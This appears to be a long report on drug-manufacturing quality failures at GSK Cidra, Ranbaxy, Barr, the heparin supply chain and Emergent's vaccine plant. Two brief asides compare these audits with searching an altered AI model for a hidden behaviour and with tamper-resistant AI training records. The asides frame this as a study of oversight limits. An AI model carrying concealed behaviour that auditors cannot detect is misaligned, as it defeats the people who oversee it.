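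The quality unit was short of staff, though it is unclear who set its budget. GSK had promised the FDA 17 more quality staff and later reported hiring 23. Eckard alleges that GSK did not mention that many experienced staff had resigned. The June auditors wanted the company to spend money on the sterile facility or close it, a decision the plant's quality director probably could not make. A quality unit doesn't need a large budget to reject a batch, but it does need enough staff to find out which batches to reject.

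The complaint contains no case of a manager shipping a batch that someone had formally rejected, apart from the unproven claim about the black market. The plant did reject batches, including the faulty Avandamet. The nearest thing to an override came in February 2003, when Eckard and two colleagues audited the plant and concluded that it should make no more Kytril until it had resolved certain questions about the process. The plant made more, but the audit finding did not have the legal force of a rejection.

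More often, it seems, no one rejected the batch. The plant released batches before finishing investigations that might have affected them. Its laboratory often attributed failed tests to laboratory error without proof, and so avoided the full investigation the rules require.

The quality unit's power was also poorly suited to the problem, because it applied to one batch or procedure at a time and Eckard's evidence concerned the whole plant. If thousands of instruments were unreliable, almost any batch record might look acceptable and still be weak evidence that the batch was sound. A quality director who took that seriously would have had to reject batch after batch, in effect closing GSK's most valuable factory. Section 211.22 would have supported each rejection, but a director who expected to be replaced after the first few might well not have rejected any.

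### How the False Claims Act helped an insider

The False Claims Act, first passed in 1863, penalizes anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for payment from the federal government. Violators owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, which was then up to $11,000. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf in a case called a *qui tam* suit. The court keeps the complaint secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates and decides whether to join. If the suit succeeds, the person who brought it can receive up to 30 percent of the recovery.

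Eckard sued in February 2004. Her lawyers argued that Medicaid and other public programs had paid for drugs made under proper quality controls, but GSK had sold them drugs made without those controls. Skillen explains that under this theory the government could recover the full price of the drugs without tracing the bad batches. This made the suit very dangerous for GSK, but the case settled before any court ruled on the theory. Her lawyers called the suit the first successful use of the whistleblower law against manufacturing violations.

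Everyone Eckard approached inside GSK was free to ignore her, but the company could not ignore a lawsuit with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The whistleblower reward also matters to someone who expects speaking up to end their career.

Jaensch and Fleder were less enthusiastic and warned companies that employees might now get rich by reporting violations many would consider routine. Other defense lawyers argue that the prospect of a reward leads employees to bypass their managers. That may happen in some cases, but Eckard raised the problems internally for a year and went to the FDA before she sued. Her lawyer said in an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Neil Getnick Takes Down Glaxo* (2010) that going to the government first was risky, because the government might have acted alone and left her with no case to file.

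GSK later had to strengthen the position of its compliance staff. Under the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement*, which GSK signed in 2012, the compliance officer for its North American drug business reports to the board at least quarterly and may go to it at any time. The officer may not be subordinate to the general counsel or the chief financial officer, and GSK must tell the government within five days if it replaces the officer. These terms would have helped with the weakness Eckard saw in the compliance department in 2003. The agreement covers manufacturing in a separate appendix.

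The lawsuit did not stop any shipments. The FDA had searched Cidra four months before Eckard filed it, and the marshals seized the tablets under warrants the FDA had sought. The settlement came more than seven years after GSK dismissed her. The Act also applies only where public money is involved, so a quality manager whose company sold nothing the government paid for could not have brought such a suit.

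## Ranbaxy and Barr: false records and tests repeated until they pass

GSK's managers had clear warnings about Cidra and kept shipping. But a quality unit with full power to reject a bad batch can still approve it in good faith if the records are misleading. At Ranbaxy Laboratories, one of India's largest drug makers, employees backdated test results and reported tests on samples that did not exist. Barr Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, ran real tests, but when a batch failed, it often tested the batch again and released it based on the passing results.

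### What Ranbaxy made up

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug applies to the FDA, and much of the application is test data from the company's own laboratories. Some of this data supports the drug's expiry date. It comes from the company's stability program, which tests stored samples at intervals such as three, six and twelve months.

At Ranbaxy's plant in Dewas, staff tested some samples weeks or months after the dates the company gave the FDA. They also ran tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when the tests should have been months apart. This made the results nearly useless for judging how fast the drug aged. According to the Department of Justice's January 2012 press release, *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the company submitted test results for samples that did not exist. It had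 also failed to keep records showing that it made drugs properly, and failed to investigate evidence that some drugs did not meet their specifications.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, an American subsidiary of Ranbaxy Laboratories, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. International Business Times' *Ranbaxy Laboratories Ltd Agrees To Pay $500 Million To Settle Felony Charges* lists three for adulterated drugs and four for false statements to the FDA. The drugs included an antibiotic and treatments for severe acne, epilepsy and nerve pain, the Associated Press (2013) reported. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

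Nobody could use the stability data to find out which of the affected tablets were weak or impure. The plea doesn't establish that all of them were.

### Who knew

In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban tells the story of Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who joined Ranbaxy in 2003 and managed information for its research division. In 2004 the head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Thakur to check the data behind the company's drugs in every market. World Health Organization inspectors had just found serious problems at an outside laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the underlying records and found false or missing data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. A reviewer who read only the finished reports would probably have missed most of this.

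Kumar took the findings to the chief executive and then, late in 2004, to a committee of the board. According to Eban, the directors neither stopped sales nor told regulators, and Kumar was instructed to destroy the presentation. He resigned soon afterwards. Thakur left in 2005 and began writing to the FDA under a false name.

In April 2007 Thakur filed a whistleblower suit under the same law Eckard had used, and his share of the settlement was $48.6 million, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Eban reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013) that the suit stayed secret until the day of the plea.

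Prosecutors charged no individual executives. The 2012 consent decree names three, but two of them took up their posts after the alleged conduct. The strongest official finding about senior people came from a private dispute. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ordered Malvinder and Shivinder Singh, the brothers who had controlled Ranbaxy, to compensate its Japanese buyer, Daiichi Sankyo, for concealing how serious Ranbaxy's regulatory problems were. The brothers denied the concealment.

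### The data reliability office and the outside expert

Ranbaxy accepted the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) sixteen months before the plea, without admitting or denying the government's allegations. The decree put one person in charge of quality at the plants it covered. It also required a new Office of Data Reliability in the United States to audit every drug application from any Ranbaxy plant before the company filed it. Ranbaxy could file almost no applications until the office was running. Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Consent Decree Includes Strict Requirements For Auditing Drug Applications* noted that such measures were uncommon in settlements over manufacturing.

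The head of the office, the Chief Data Reliability Officer, had the authority to prohibit any application. Before approving one, the officer had to:

- obtain a complete electronic history of the data, and certifications from every employee who had generated or processed them
- look for false statements, and for irregularities frequent or similar enough to form a pattern
- send the FDA the histories in which the office found either
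- certify that, after diligent investigation, the data were accurate and complete to the best of the officer's knowledge

The officer reported directly to the managing director and could only recommend that the company discipline someone or withdraw an application. But the FDA had to receive a report of each recommendation within five days, so a managing director at Ranbaxy could no longer ignore the officer's advice without any regulator learning of it, as Eckard's superiors at GSK could ignore hers. The officer also had to appear before the board at least once a year, and at its next scheduled meeting after finding a false statement. Employees could report suspected violations to the officer anonymously through a worldwide telephone line. The paragraph creating the post does not protect the officer from dismissal.

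The office dealt with future applications, and Ranbaxy had to hire a Data Integrity Expert to review past ones. The expert had to be an outsider with no other financial or personal ties to the company. The expert first interviewed current employees, tried to trace those who had left, and used organization charts to work out which managers had been in post when the wrongdoing occurred and whether they could still influence data. The expert then audited the applications.

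Ranbaxy paid the expert, which would normally be a reason to doubt the expert's independence, but the Maryland court addressed this through the terms of the contract. The expert had to tell the FDA about any dispute with the company within 15 days and could meet the agency alone at any time. Every report, including interim ones, went to the FDA and Ranbaxy at the same time, so managers could not soften a finding before the FDA read it.

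Because of these findings, Ranbaxy had to withdraw applications that contained false statements, with an exception for some data it had already replaced. It would also lose any application that the expert had not audited within four years. It gave up any claim to 180 days of exclusivity on three pending drugs, a period in which the first generic copy faces little competition. Anyone the company identified as having knowingly directed or condoned the wrongdoing had to leave any position of authority over FDA matters within 30 days. By August 2012 the FDA had withdrawn 27 applications at Ranbaxy's request (Gaffney, 2012, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*).

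A second outside expert had to inspect the covered factories and certify that Ranbaxy had corrected their faults before the FDA would let them supply the American market again. After that, an auditor would inspect them every six months for a year, then annually for at least four more years.

These measures did not reform the whole company quickly. The new office had to audit applications from Ranbaxy's Toansa plant, which made active ingredients, but the decree's manufacturing restrictions did not initially cover the plant. In January 2014 inspectors found that staff there had retested failing materials until they passed and had not reported or investigated the failures, according to FiercePharma's *FDA prohibits Ranbaxy's Toansa, India facility from producing and distributing drugs*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that staff had also overwritten raw data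 files until the results were acceptable. The FDA barred the plant from supplying the United States. According to Citeline's *The Quality Lowdown*, the agency later invoked the decree again at the former Ranbaxy plant in Mohali, now owned by Sun Pharmaceutical, where inspectors had pieced together torn records from the trash and found backdating.

### Why a second test is tempting

The FDA had gone to court over Barr's repeated testing two decades before it inspected Toansa. Barr made about sixty generic drugs at plants in New York and New Jersey. In 1989, 1991 and 1992, inspectors criticized its handling of failed tests, and the government then asked a federal judge to restrict what it could sell.

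Retesting is sometimes reasonable. An analyst may miscalculate or use a faulty instrument, and destroying a sound batch because of such an error would be wasteful. But each repeat also gives a bad batch another chance to pass. Suppose a bad batch passes any one test 20 percent of the time, because samples vary and measurements are imprecise. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. With ten tests, the chance rises to about 89 percent.

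Retesting a batch does not improve it. A quality unit that sees four failures and a pass has good reason to reject the batch, but if it sees only the pass, it can't distinguish the batch from a good one. Suppose one batch in ten is bad, good batches always pass, and bad ones pass 20 percent of the time. With a single test, about 2 percent of released batches would be bad. Allowing up to five tries would raise that to about 7 percent. The true effect may be smaller because real retests are not fully independent, and a second measurement of the same powder will repeat any fault in the sample.

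### When a firm may discard a failing result

In 1993 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey found in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* that Barr had broken the law, but it accepted neither side's position on when a batch fails. The government argued that one failing result was enough to condemn a batch unless the firm could invalidate that result, an absolute approach that Judge Alfred Wolin called "extreme". Barr argued that a batch had failed only if further tests confirmed the first result.

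Under the ruling, a firm must start investigating before it retests. The analyst reports the result to a supervisor, and together they review the notebook, calculations and instrument and record their findings. The next step depends on the cause.

| What the investigation finds | The first result | What the firm may do |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory error | The firm may discard it | Run a limited retest to replace it |
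| No clear cause | It still counts | Retest more extensively, up to a limit fixed in advance, and reject the batch if the results are unsatisfactory |
| A fault in production | It stands | Reject or properly reprocess the batch; more testing alone cannot save it |

Most of the argument was about the middle row. The judge left the number of retests to scientific judgment but said, based on an FDA inspector's testimony, that seven passes out of eight might overcome an unexplained failure, while three out of four or five out of six would not.

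Barr's rule was much looser. Two more analysts tested the same sample, and if both of their results passed and the average of all three was within limits, the company released the batch. For a drug that must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labeled strength, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, although the batch's true strength might be slightly below 90 percent. Barr said that other firms did the same, but the judge did not accept this as a defense.

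Requiring seven clean retests instead of two makes a borderline batch much less likely to pass. A batch that passes each test half the time and has just failed once would pass two retests in a row one time in four, but seven in a row only one time in 128. A sound batch that passes 98 percent of the time would still pass all seven about 87 percent of the time. These figures again assume independent tests, and they suggest that a demanding rule need not mean discarding many good batches.

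The judge was stricter about resampling, in which the analyst takes new material from the batch. A firm needs evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative, unless the official testing standard calls for another one. In one batch of Barr's aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained only about 65 percent of the labeled codeine. Barr ran fifty more tests, all of which passed, and released the batch. But if 2 percent of the tablets were that weak, fifty more would all pass about 36 percent of the time. The passing tablets therefore could not show that the weak one was a mistake, and the judge ordered a recall.

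Barr had to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its processes worked. It could keep selling 15 others while it did the same for them, but only under stricter testing. Wolin also had little confidence in Barr's decision to let an employee with no scientific training give final approval to failure investigations. A later court order required Barr to tell the FDA about every out-of-specification result on suspended products it reintroduced, according to Pink Sheet's *BARR LABS OUT-OF-SPEC TEST RESULTS FOR ALL REINTRODUCED PRODUCTS MUST BE REPORTED*. The FDA wrote the original ruling's approach to retesting into its guide for inspecting laboratories, as Pink Sheet's *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS* described.

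### Rules that make records harder to falsify

Wolin's rule works only if the people who decide learn of the first failure. Laboratory software can make it easy to delete or overwrite a result, and the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency expects firms to prevent this. The guidance is nonbinding, but much of it interprets binding rules on complete records.

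Firms must keep original records or true copies. For some instruments a paper printout is not enough, because an analyst can reprocess the electronic file to make a peak look smaller, or print only the part of a graph that shows no contaminant. Analysts must not write results on scrap paper and copy them into a notebook later. Even when a firm has a sound reason to invalidate a failing result, the batch record sent to the quality unit must include that result and the investigation that justified invalidating it.

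Software should also keep an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted each record. The quality unit must review the audit trails for production and control records before it releases a batch. The FDA advises firms to assign the system administrator role, including any rights to alter files and settings, to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. Employees may not share a login that lets them change data, because the audit trail would then not show which person made a change.

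Before testing a batch, a laboratory runs a standard solution to check that the instrument is working. Some laboratories used material from the batch itself for this check, so they could find out whether it would pass before the official test began. The FDA's guidance addresses this practice specifically, and the agency treats it as a disguised form of "testing into compliance", its term for repeating tests until one passes.

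These controls protect a result after an instrument has produced it. They are much weaker against an analyst who tests tablets from a better batch, because the audit trail would accurately record a test of the wrong sample. Tamper-resistant records of AI training would have a similar limit. Ranbaxy's decree relied on interviews as well as files, and interviews may be the only way to discover some kinds of fraud.

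### Retesting in 2026

Companies still release products that failed a first test because they passed a second. In an April 2026 warning letter, *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (2026), the FDA told a maker of over-the-counter skin products that passing retests alone could not invalidate a failing result. The company had released batches based on such retests without thoroughly investigating why the first tests failed, according to RAPS's *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application*.

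The FDA issued a second letter, *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026), in July. Between May 2024 and July 2025, this California firm did not adequately investigate 51 unacceptable test results, some involving bacteria, from the water it used to make its drugs. It took new samples and tested again "to obtain passing results", and kept using the water. Sometimes it closed the failed outlet until a test there passed, while drawing water from other outlets on the same system.

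The FDA found that Spa De Soleil had not enabled its quality unit "to exercise proper authority". Inspectors had cited similar violations in 2021, and the company had promised then to correct them. The FDA's letter does not accuse the company of falsifying its results, as Ranbaxy had.

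## Contaminated heparin: an adulterant that passed the release test

Ranbaxy's own staff falsified its results, so a reviewer with the original files could have found the fraud. In the 2007–08 crisis over heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, the deception probably began with suppliers several steps away from the company that sold the drug. Someone added a cheap substitute to the raw material. The substitute also slowed clotting, so the contaminated drug passed the official potency test. Baxter Healthcare sold it to American hospitals and clinics until patients began having severe reactions.

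### From village workshops to Baxter

Kidney patients receive heparin during dialysis, and surgeons use it in heart operations. The drug comes from the lining of pig intestines. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a mixture of sugar chains that vary in length and in where they carry sulfate groups. A laboratory therefore can't identify heparin by looking for one exact molecule.

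*Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the heparin supply chain. Thousands of small Chinese pig farms processed intestines in village workshops. Traders called consolidators bought crude heparin from many workshops and mixed it into larger lots. Other manufacturers refined the lots into the active ingredient. Baxter, which supplied about half of the American market, bought its ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), which had plants in Wisconsin and in Changzhou, China.

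Each mixing step made it harder to trace a bad lot to its source. The incentive to stretch the supply was also growing, because the number of Chinese pig farmers had fallen by 40 percent in the five years before the crisis.

### Why the potency test missed it

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a nongovernmental body, sets the quality standards that drugs sold in the country must legally meet. Its heparin standard dated from 1950 and relied on a test that compared how strongly a sample and a known reference slowed clotting. According to the review *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, the test rested on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be less potent and so fail.

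A potency test can detect an inert filler. If a supplier replaced a fifth of a batch with starch, the potency would drop by about a fifth. But the substitute in this case was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is an inexpensive arthritis supplement, and chemical treatment can add sulfate groups until it resembles heparin, which is also highly sulfated. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, told reporters that OSCS "mimics heparin's activities", BioPharm International reported. Some raw batches contained as little as 2 percent OSCS and others as much as 60 percent, according to BioWorld's *Warning letter shows vulnerabilities of crude heparin used in API*.

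OSCS does not occur in nature, which is the main reason to think someone added it on purpose. Researchers disagreed about whether its makers started from animal cartilage or from a byproduct of heparin production. FDA investigators believed Chinese makers of crude heparin had added it to cut costs. But nobody has identified the culprits, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) notes, so the motive remains an inference.

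Chinese dairy suppliers also cheated a different test in the same period. They watered down milk and added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to hide the dilution from laboratories that estimated protein by measuring nitrogen. Officials attributed the deaths of six babies to the contaminated milk.

### How doctors and chemists found the contaminant

In November 2007, children at a Missouri hospital began reacting within minutes of starting dialysis. Their faces swelled, their hearts raced and their blood pressure fell. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the cluster on 7 January 2008 and asked kidney specialists across the country about similar cases. Two days later, a dialysis supply company reported about 50 to the agency. CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008) describes 65 confirmed or probable cases in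 12 states by the end of January. In 61 of them, the patient had received Baxter heparin.

Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January and soon wanted to recall almost all its heparin. The FDA asked it to wait until APP Pharmaceuticals, the other large supplier, could make enough to prevent a dangerous shortage. In the meantime the agency advised doctors who had only Baxter's product to use the lowest dose they could and give it slowly. Baxter issued the wider recall on 29 February.

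By late February the FDA could distinguish contaminated lots from clean ones but did not yet know what the contaminant was. It published its screening methods on 6 March and identified OSCS on 17 March. One method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals that depend on its chemical structure. Another, capillary electrophoresis, separates molecules by using an electric field to draw them through a thin tube. The FDA (2008) explained that the contaminant's structure was very hard to work out because heparin is complex and contains natural contaminants almost identical to OSCS. Marco Guerrini and colleagues published the structure in Nature Biotechnology that April, after matching the contaminant to OSCS they had made from chondroitin sulfate.

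The same month, Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008) showed in *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events* how OSCS could cause the reactions. They screened 29 lots without knowing which were suspect. All 13 lots associated with reactions contained OSCS, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. In human plasma, OSCS activated proteins that lead to the release of bradykinin, which lowers blood pressure by widening blood vessels. Infusions of OSCS lowered blood pressure in pigs.

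David Blossom and colleagues at the CDC added epidemiological evidence in the New England Journal of Medicine that December. They studied 152 reactions and compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. Facilities that used Baxter heparin were significantly more likely to have reported reactions. The investigators knew which lot the patient had received for 54 reactions, and 52 of those followed contaminated heparin. Together with the laboratory results, these findings make a strong case that OSCS caused the outbreak.

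The FDA needed outside experts to identify the contaminant. GAO found that two scientists who helped the agency without pay were also paid consultants to companies associated with the contaminated heparin. One had co-founded another company that was awaiting FDA approval for a heparin product. GAO did not find that these ties had distorted the science, but it criticized the FDA for failing to weigh or fully disclose them.

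### How many people died

Nobody has established how many deaths the contaminant caused. NEJM Clinician reports 81 deaths linked to Baxter's vials by April 2008, while BioWorld attributes 149 deaths worldwide to adulterated heparin. *Heparin Mimetics*, a scientific review, cites 246 recorded deaths among patients who received heparin during the period, but describes the contamination only as a potential cause.

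The FDA analyzed 94 reports of deaths associated with heparin and concluded that the drug was a "probable or likely" cause of three. It did not know whether the heparin in those three cases was contaminated. Only 13 of the 94 reports included a lot number, according to GAO. The FDA could determine in only 12 cases whether the heparin was contaminated. Five of those patients had received contaminated heparin and seven had not. Many of the patients in the 94 reports were already very ill.

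The larger totals therefore probably include people whom OSCS did not kill. But OSCS may have killed more than three people, because doctors did not have to report deaths to the FDA and could easily have blamed them on the patient's illness. Contamination was also hard to notice. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2012) points out that most people who received contaminated heparin had no bad reaction.

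### Why nobody had inspected the Changzhou plant

The FDA approved SPL's Changzhou plant as a source for Baxter in 2004 without visiting it. Officials had checked the inspection history of another firm with a similar name, according to PharmTech's *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny*. Joe Famulare of the agency's compliance office called this an "isolated situation". China's drug regulator had not inspected the plant either, because it classified SPL's Chinese business as a chemicals manufacturer. Baxter did not do its own audit of the plant until 2007, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin*.

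The mistaken name was only part of the problem. GAO found that the FDA had inspected no Chinese heparin firm in the 20 months before the crisis. Foreign inspections were expensive, and the agency had incomplete information about the workshops and limited power to make foreign companies admit its inspectors.

FDA staff finally inspected the Changzhou plant in February 2008. The warning letter that followed cited unclean tanks, raw material from unacceptable vendors and no means of removing impurities, according to PBS News Hour's *FDA Links Heparin Deaths to Contaminated Chinese Supply* (2008). An inspection in 2004 might have found similar weaknesses, but probably not OSCS, because the earliest contamination that companies later found in their stored samples dated from May 2006.

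Inspectors had even less success further up the chain, where two consolidators refused them full access. One would not show them its laboratory or records. The FDA classified both inspections as "no action indicated", partly because it believed that a refusal was not usually enough to block a company's imports. Chinese officials declined the FDA's request for a criminal investigation and denied that the contamination had happened in China.

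### New tests and stricter supplier checks

The USP revised its heparin standard in three stages, which Szajek and colleagues describe.

| Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | NMR and capillary electrophoresis, to confirm identity and detect OSCS |
| October 2009 | A potency test based on two specific clotting enzymes replaced the general clotting test; a form of chromatography, which separates a mixture's components, replaced electrophoresis |
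| May 2014 | New limits on the length of the sugar chains; tighter limits on protein and other impurities |

The chromatography method can detect OSCS at 0.1 percent of a sample, far below the amounts BioWorld reports. An adulterated sample is also less likely to pass the new potency test, which measures heparin's action on particular enzymes without interference from OSCS.

The FDA also placed more emphasis on supplier qualification, in which a manufacturer checks, both before and after it starts buying, that a supplier can reliably provide the right material. It pressed firms to trace crude heparin back to qualified suppliers. GAO describes one firm that began testing for OSCS, audited its suppliers more often and permanently dropped two of them. The FDA also tested imports, and by June 2010 it had found OSCS in three of 141 samples. One came from a shipment in December 2008, months after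 the outbreak had ended.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA wider powers to inspect suppliers and to detain or destroy adulterated drugs. That year the agency added 14 Chinese companies to a list that already included eight others and let it stop their shipments at the border, according to RAPS's *Chinese Suppliers Tied to Tainted Heparin* (2012). In 2014 it added another company for refusing to admit investigators. It had responded less firmly to the two consolidators when they allowed only limited inspections.

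Some manufacturers still rely on their suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' analyses are reliable. RAPS (2020) reported that the FDA had faulted JHS Svendgaard, an Indian maker of hygiene products, for this.

### Whether better testing was enough

The heparin case supports the principle that a manufacturer must build quality into its process and cannot rely on testing the finished product. The clotting test measured one of heparin's effects, and companies took a good result as evidence that the material was heparin. This was reasonable when contamination was accidental, since few accidental contaminants would slow clotting, but much less so once a supplier could choose a contaminant that did. Even a quality unit with full authority to reject a batch would have had no reason to do so based on the clotting test.

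Yet better product tests did catch OSCS. A test can also find a contaminant its designers don't already know, so the principle is too strong if it means otherwise. The FDA separated bad lots from good ones before it had identified the contaminant. The current NMR test requires certain regions of the spectrum to contain no signals, so it may detect an unfamiliar substance that produces one there. Chemists had published work on checking heparin's purity with NMR as early as 1989, but the official standard did not require NMR testing until patients had been harmed.

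Those patients' reactions also showed the chemists which lots to compare, a clue that would not have been available in routine testing. Auditors have no such clue when they search an altered AI model for a hidden behavior that nobody has yet seen.

Process controls have limits too. A workshop willing to sell counterfeit heparin would presumably also falsify its records. An auditor would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a comparison of how much heparin a supplier sells with how many pigs' intestines it processes. American rules require a similar yield check inside drug plants, but this comparison would be difficult to make across thousands of workshops that can turn inspectors away.

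Szajek and colleagues, who include staff from the FDA, the USP and Baxter, do not think any other contaminant could "get past" the new tests. They have a stake in those tests, but their confidence is reasonable because a substitute would now have to resemble heparin in structure, charge, chain length and effect on two enzymes all at once. Making one might cost more than buying real heparin, which would remove the profit in cheating but would not deter someone willing to pay to harm patients.

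## Emergent's vaccine plant: quality control under pressure of time

In early 2021, Emergent BioSolutions was making Covid-19 vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. A quality test there caught a contaminated batch before any patient received it, whereas the contaminant in heparin had got past the official potency test. Emergent, its customers and the FDA rejected a lot of material between them, but nobody got the plant's faults fixed, even though auditors had found many of them before production began. The eventual loss was equivalent to about 525 million doses.

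Much of the internal detail comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). Staff wrote it for two Democratic committee chairs, and it sharply criticizes the Trump administration, which awarded the contract. But it quotes company emails and audits at length, and FDA records support its main findings about the plant.

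### Two vaccines in one building

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May 2020, mostly to keep factory space ready for production under GMP. The government paid about $27 million a month for this whether or not Emergent made any vaccine, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021).

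Emergent had already reached an initial agreement with Johnson & Johnson in April. Nobody yet knew which vaccines would work, and the government directed Emergent to give other space at Bayview to AstraZeneca. Because the need was urgent, Emergent began making both companies' vaccines at full scale immediately, as it later explained to the FDA in *Emergent Manufacturing Operations Baltimore, LLC's Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021). By the end of July it had contracts worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca.

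Both vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into human cells. Bayview grew each virus in living cells inside tanks called bioreactors and produced drug substance, the bulk ingredient of the finished vaccine. With two live viruses in one building, workers had to keep people, materials and waste from carrying either virus into the other's production area.

### What everyone knew beforehand

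The warnings started before the contract and came from almost everyone who looked at the plant:

- In April 2020 BARDA, the HHS agency that funds emergency medicines, found "inadequate quality unit oversight" at Bayview. FDA inspectors found untrained employees and poor separation between work areas.
- In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. Both customers' auditors found weak contamination controls, and an adviser to Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, rated the risks from staffing and compliance as significant.
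- By July BARDA had made three "critical" findings, one of them about the quality unit. Emergent began commercial production for AstraZeneca late that month.
- In October Johnson & Johnson's reviewers listed mold, damaged floors, crowded equipment and a need to review past deviations. Its senior executives agreed to go ahead in November.

At GSK's Cidra plant, a quality manager had urged reluctant executives to stop shipping, but at Emergent one of the harshest critics of the quality department was Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing. In June 2020 Kirk wrote to a colleague that saying quality had room to improve was "a huge understatement", and that he had been warning senior executives about it for years. A month later he assured AstraZeneca that Bayview had suitable quality systems.

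The next February, Emergent's board committee on pay gave Kirk a bonus of about $320,000, plus $100,000 for expanding the company's Covid-19 work. None of the executives' performance reviews mentioned the problems at Bayview.

Some warnings did not reach the people making decisions. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official whose office awarded the contract, later said nobody had told him about the April findings.

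### How one vaccine got into the other

Emergent made AstraZeneca's vaccine in Area 3 of the plant and, from November 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in Area 2. Workers at first weighed the Johnson & Johnson ingredients inside Area 2, but in December both areas began using a common weighing room. Production also reached full scale that month, and the plant generated more contaminated waste than its sterilizing equipment could handle promptly. Emergent had not checked the building's capacity to treat waste before it brought in one of the two vaccines.

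From January, workers removed waste from Area 3 every day, and some of it passed through the common weighing area. FDA inspectors later watched the security footage and described it in their Form 483, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published. The footage showed workers dragging unsealed bags of AstraZeneca waste across the floor, knocking them against containers of raw materials, and squashing the bags down by hand near ingredients waiting to go into Area 2.

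On 4 February one worker entered Area 3, weighed ingredients for the nutrient medium that feeds the Johnson & Johnson cells, and then loaded materials into a bioreactor in Area 2. The worker left no record of showering or changing in between. Another employee entered both areas on 19 days in about a month and logged only one shower.

The FDA concluded that the medium had most probably picked up AstraZeneca's virus in the weighing area, through contact with the waste route. Emergent's first investigation had not considered the worker who weighed the ingredients. After the inspectors pointed this out, the company opened a second investigation that examined more than twenty possible factors.

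Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result for the batch on 5 March and confirmed by 15 March that the batch was contaminated with a virus. It told Emergent the next day and the FDA on 26 March. The press first reported the loss of up to 15 million doses on 31 March. Johnson & Johnson stressed that its quality control process had identified the bad batch. Emergent said the batch had never left its control or gone on to the next stage of production.

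The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant on 3 April and ended AstraZeneca production there on 11 April. FDA inspectors arrived the following day. On 16 April, six weeks after the first abnormal result, the FDA asked Emergent to stop making new material and quarantine what it had.

### Who had to approve a batch

Under 21 CFR 211.22, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca still had to approve or reject what Emergent made for them. Emergent's quality staff also reviewed each batch, so each one needed approval from both Emergent and the client. Unusually, it also needed the FDA's approval, because the agency had not authorized the plant to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

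Johnson & Johnson audited the plant, tested the drug substance and placed some of its own quality staff there. But it depended on Emergent for access, and in early February 2021 Emergent turned down repeated requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit before an FDA inspection. Johnson & Johnson had the legal duty to judge the product, but it either could not or did not insist on visiting the factory that week.

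AstraZeneca had a separate quality agreement with Emergent and also audited the plant. After microbes ruined several batches that autumn, AstraZeneca sent in its own specialists, who partly blamed poor cleaning. Its chief microbiologist saw one worker without a hairnet and another sitting on the floor.

BARDA also audited Bayview, while HHS paid to reserve it. The FDA visited in September 2020 and February 2021 and recommended improvements, but was somewhat lenient with Emergent. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, later told congressional staff "Shame on us" for assuming that an experienced manufacturer would do the job well.

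None of these organizations made Emergent finish the repairs before it started production. Both customers accepted Emergent's plans to fix the faults and promised to work closely with the company. There were so many reviewers that each may have expected another to make sure the work got done.

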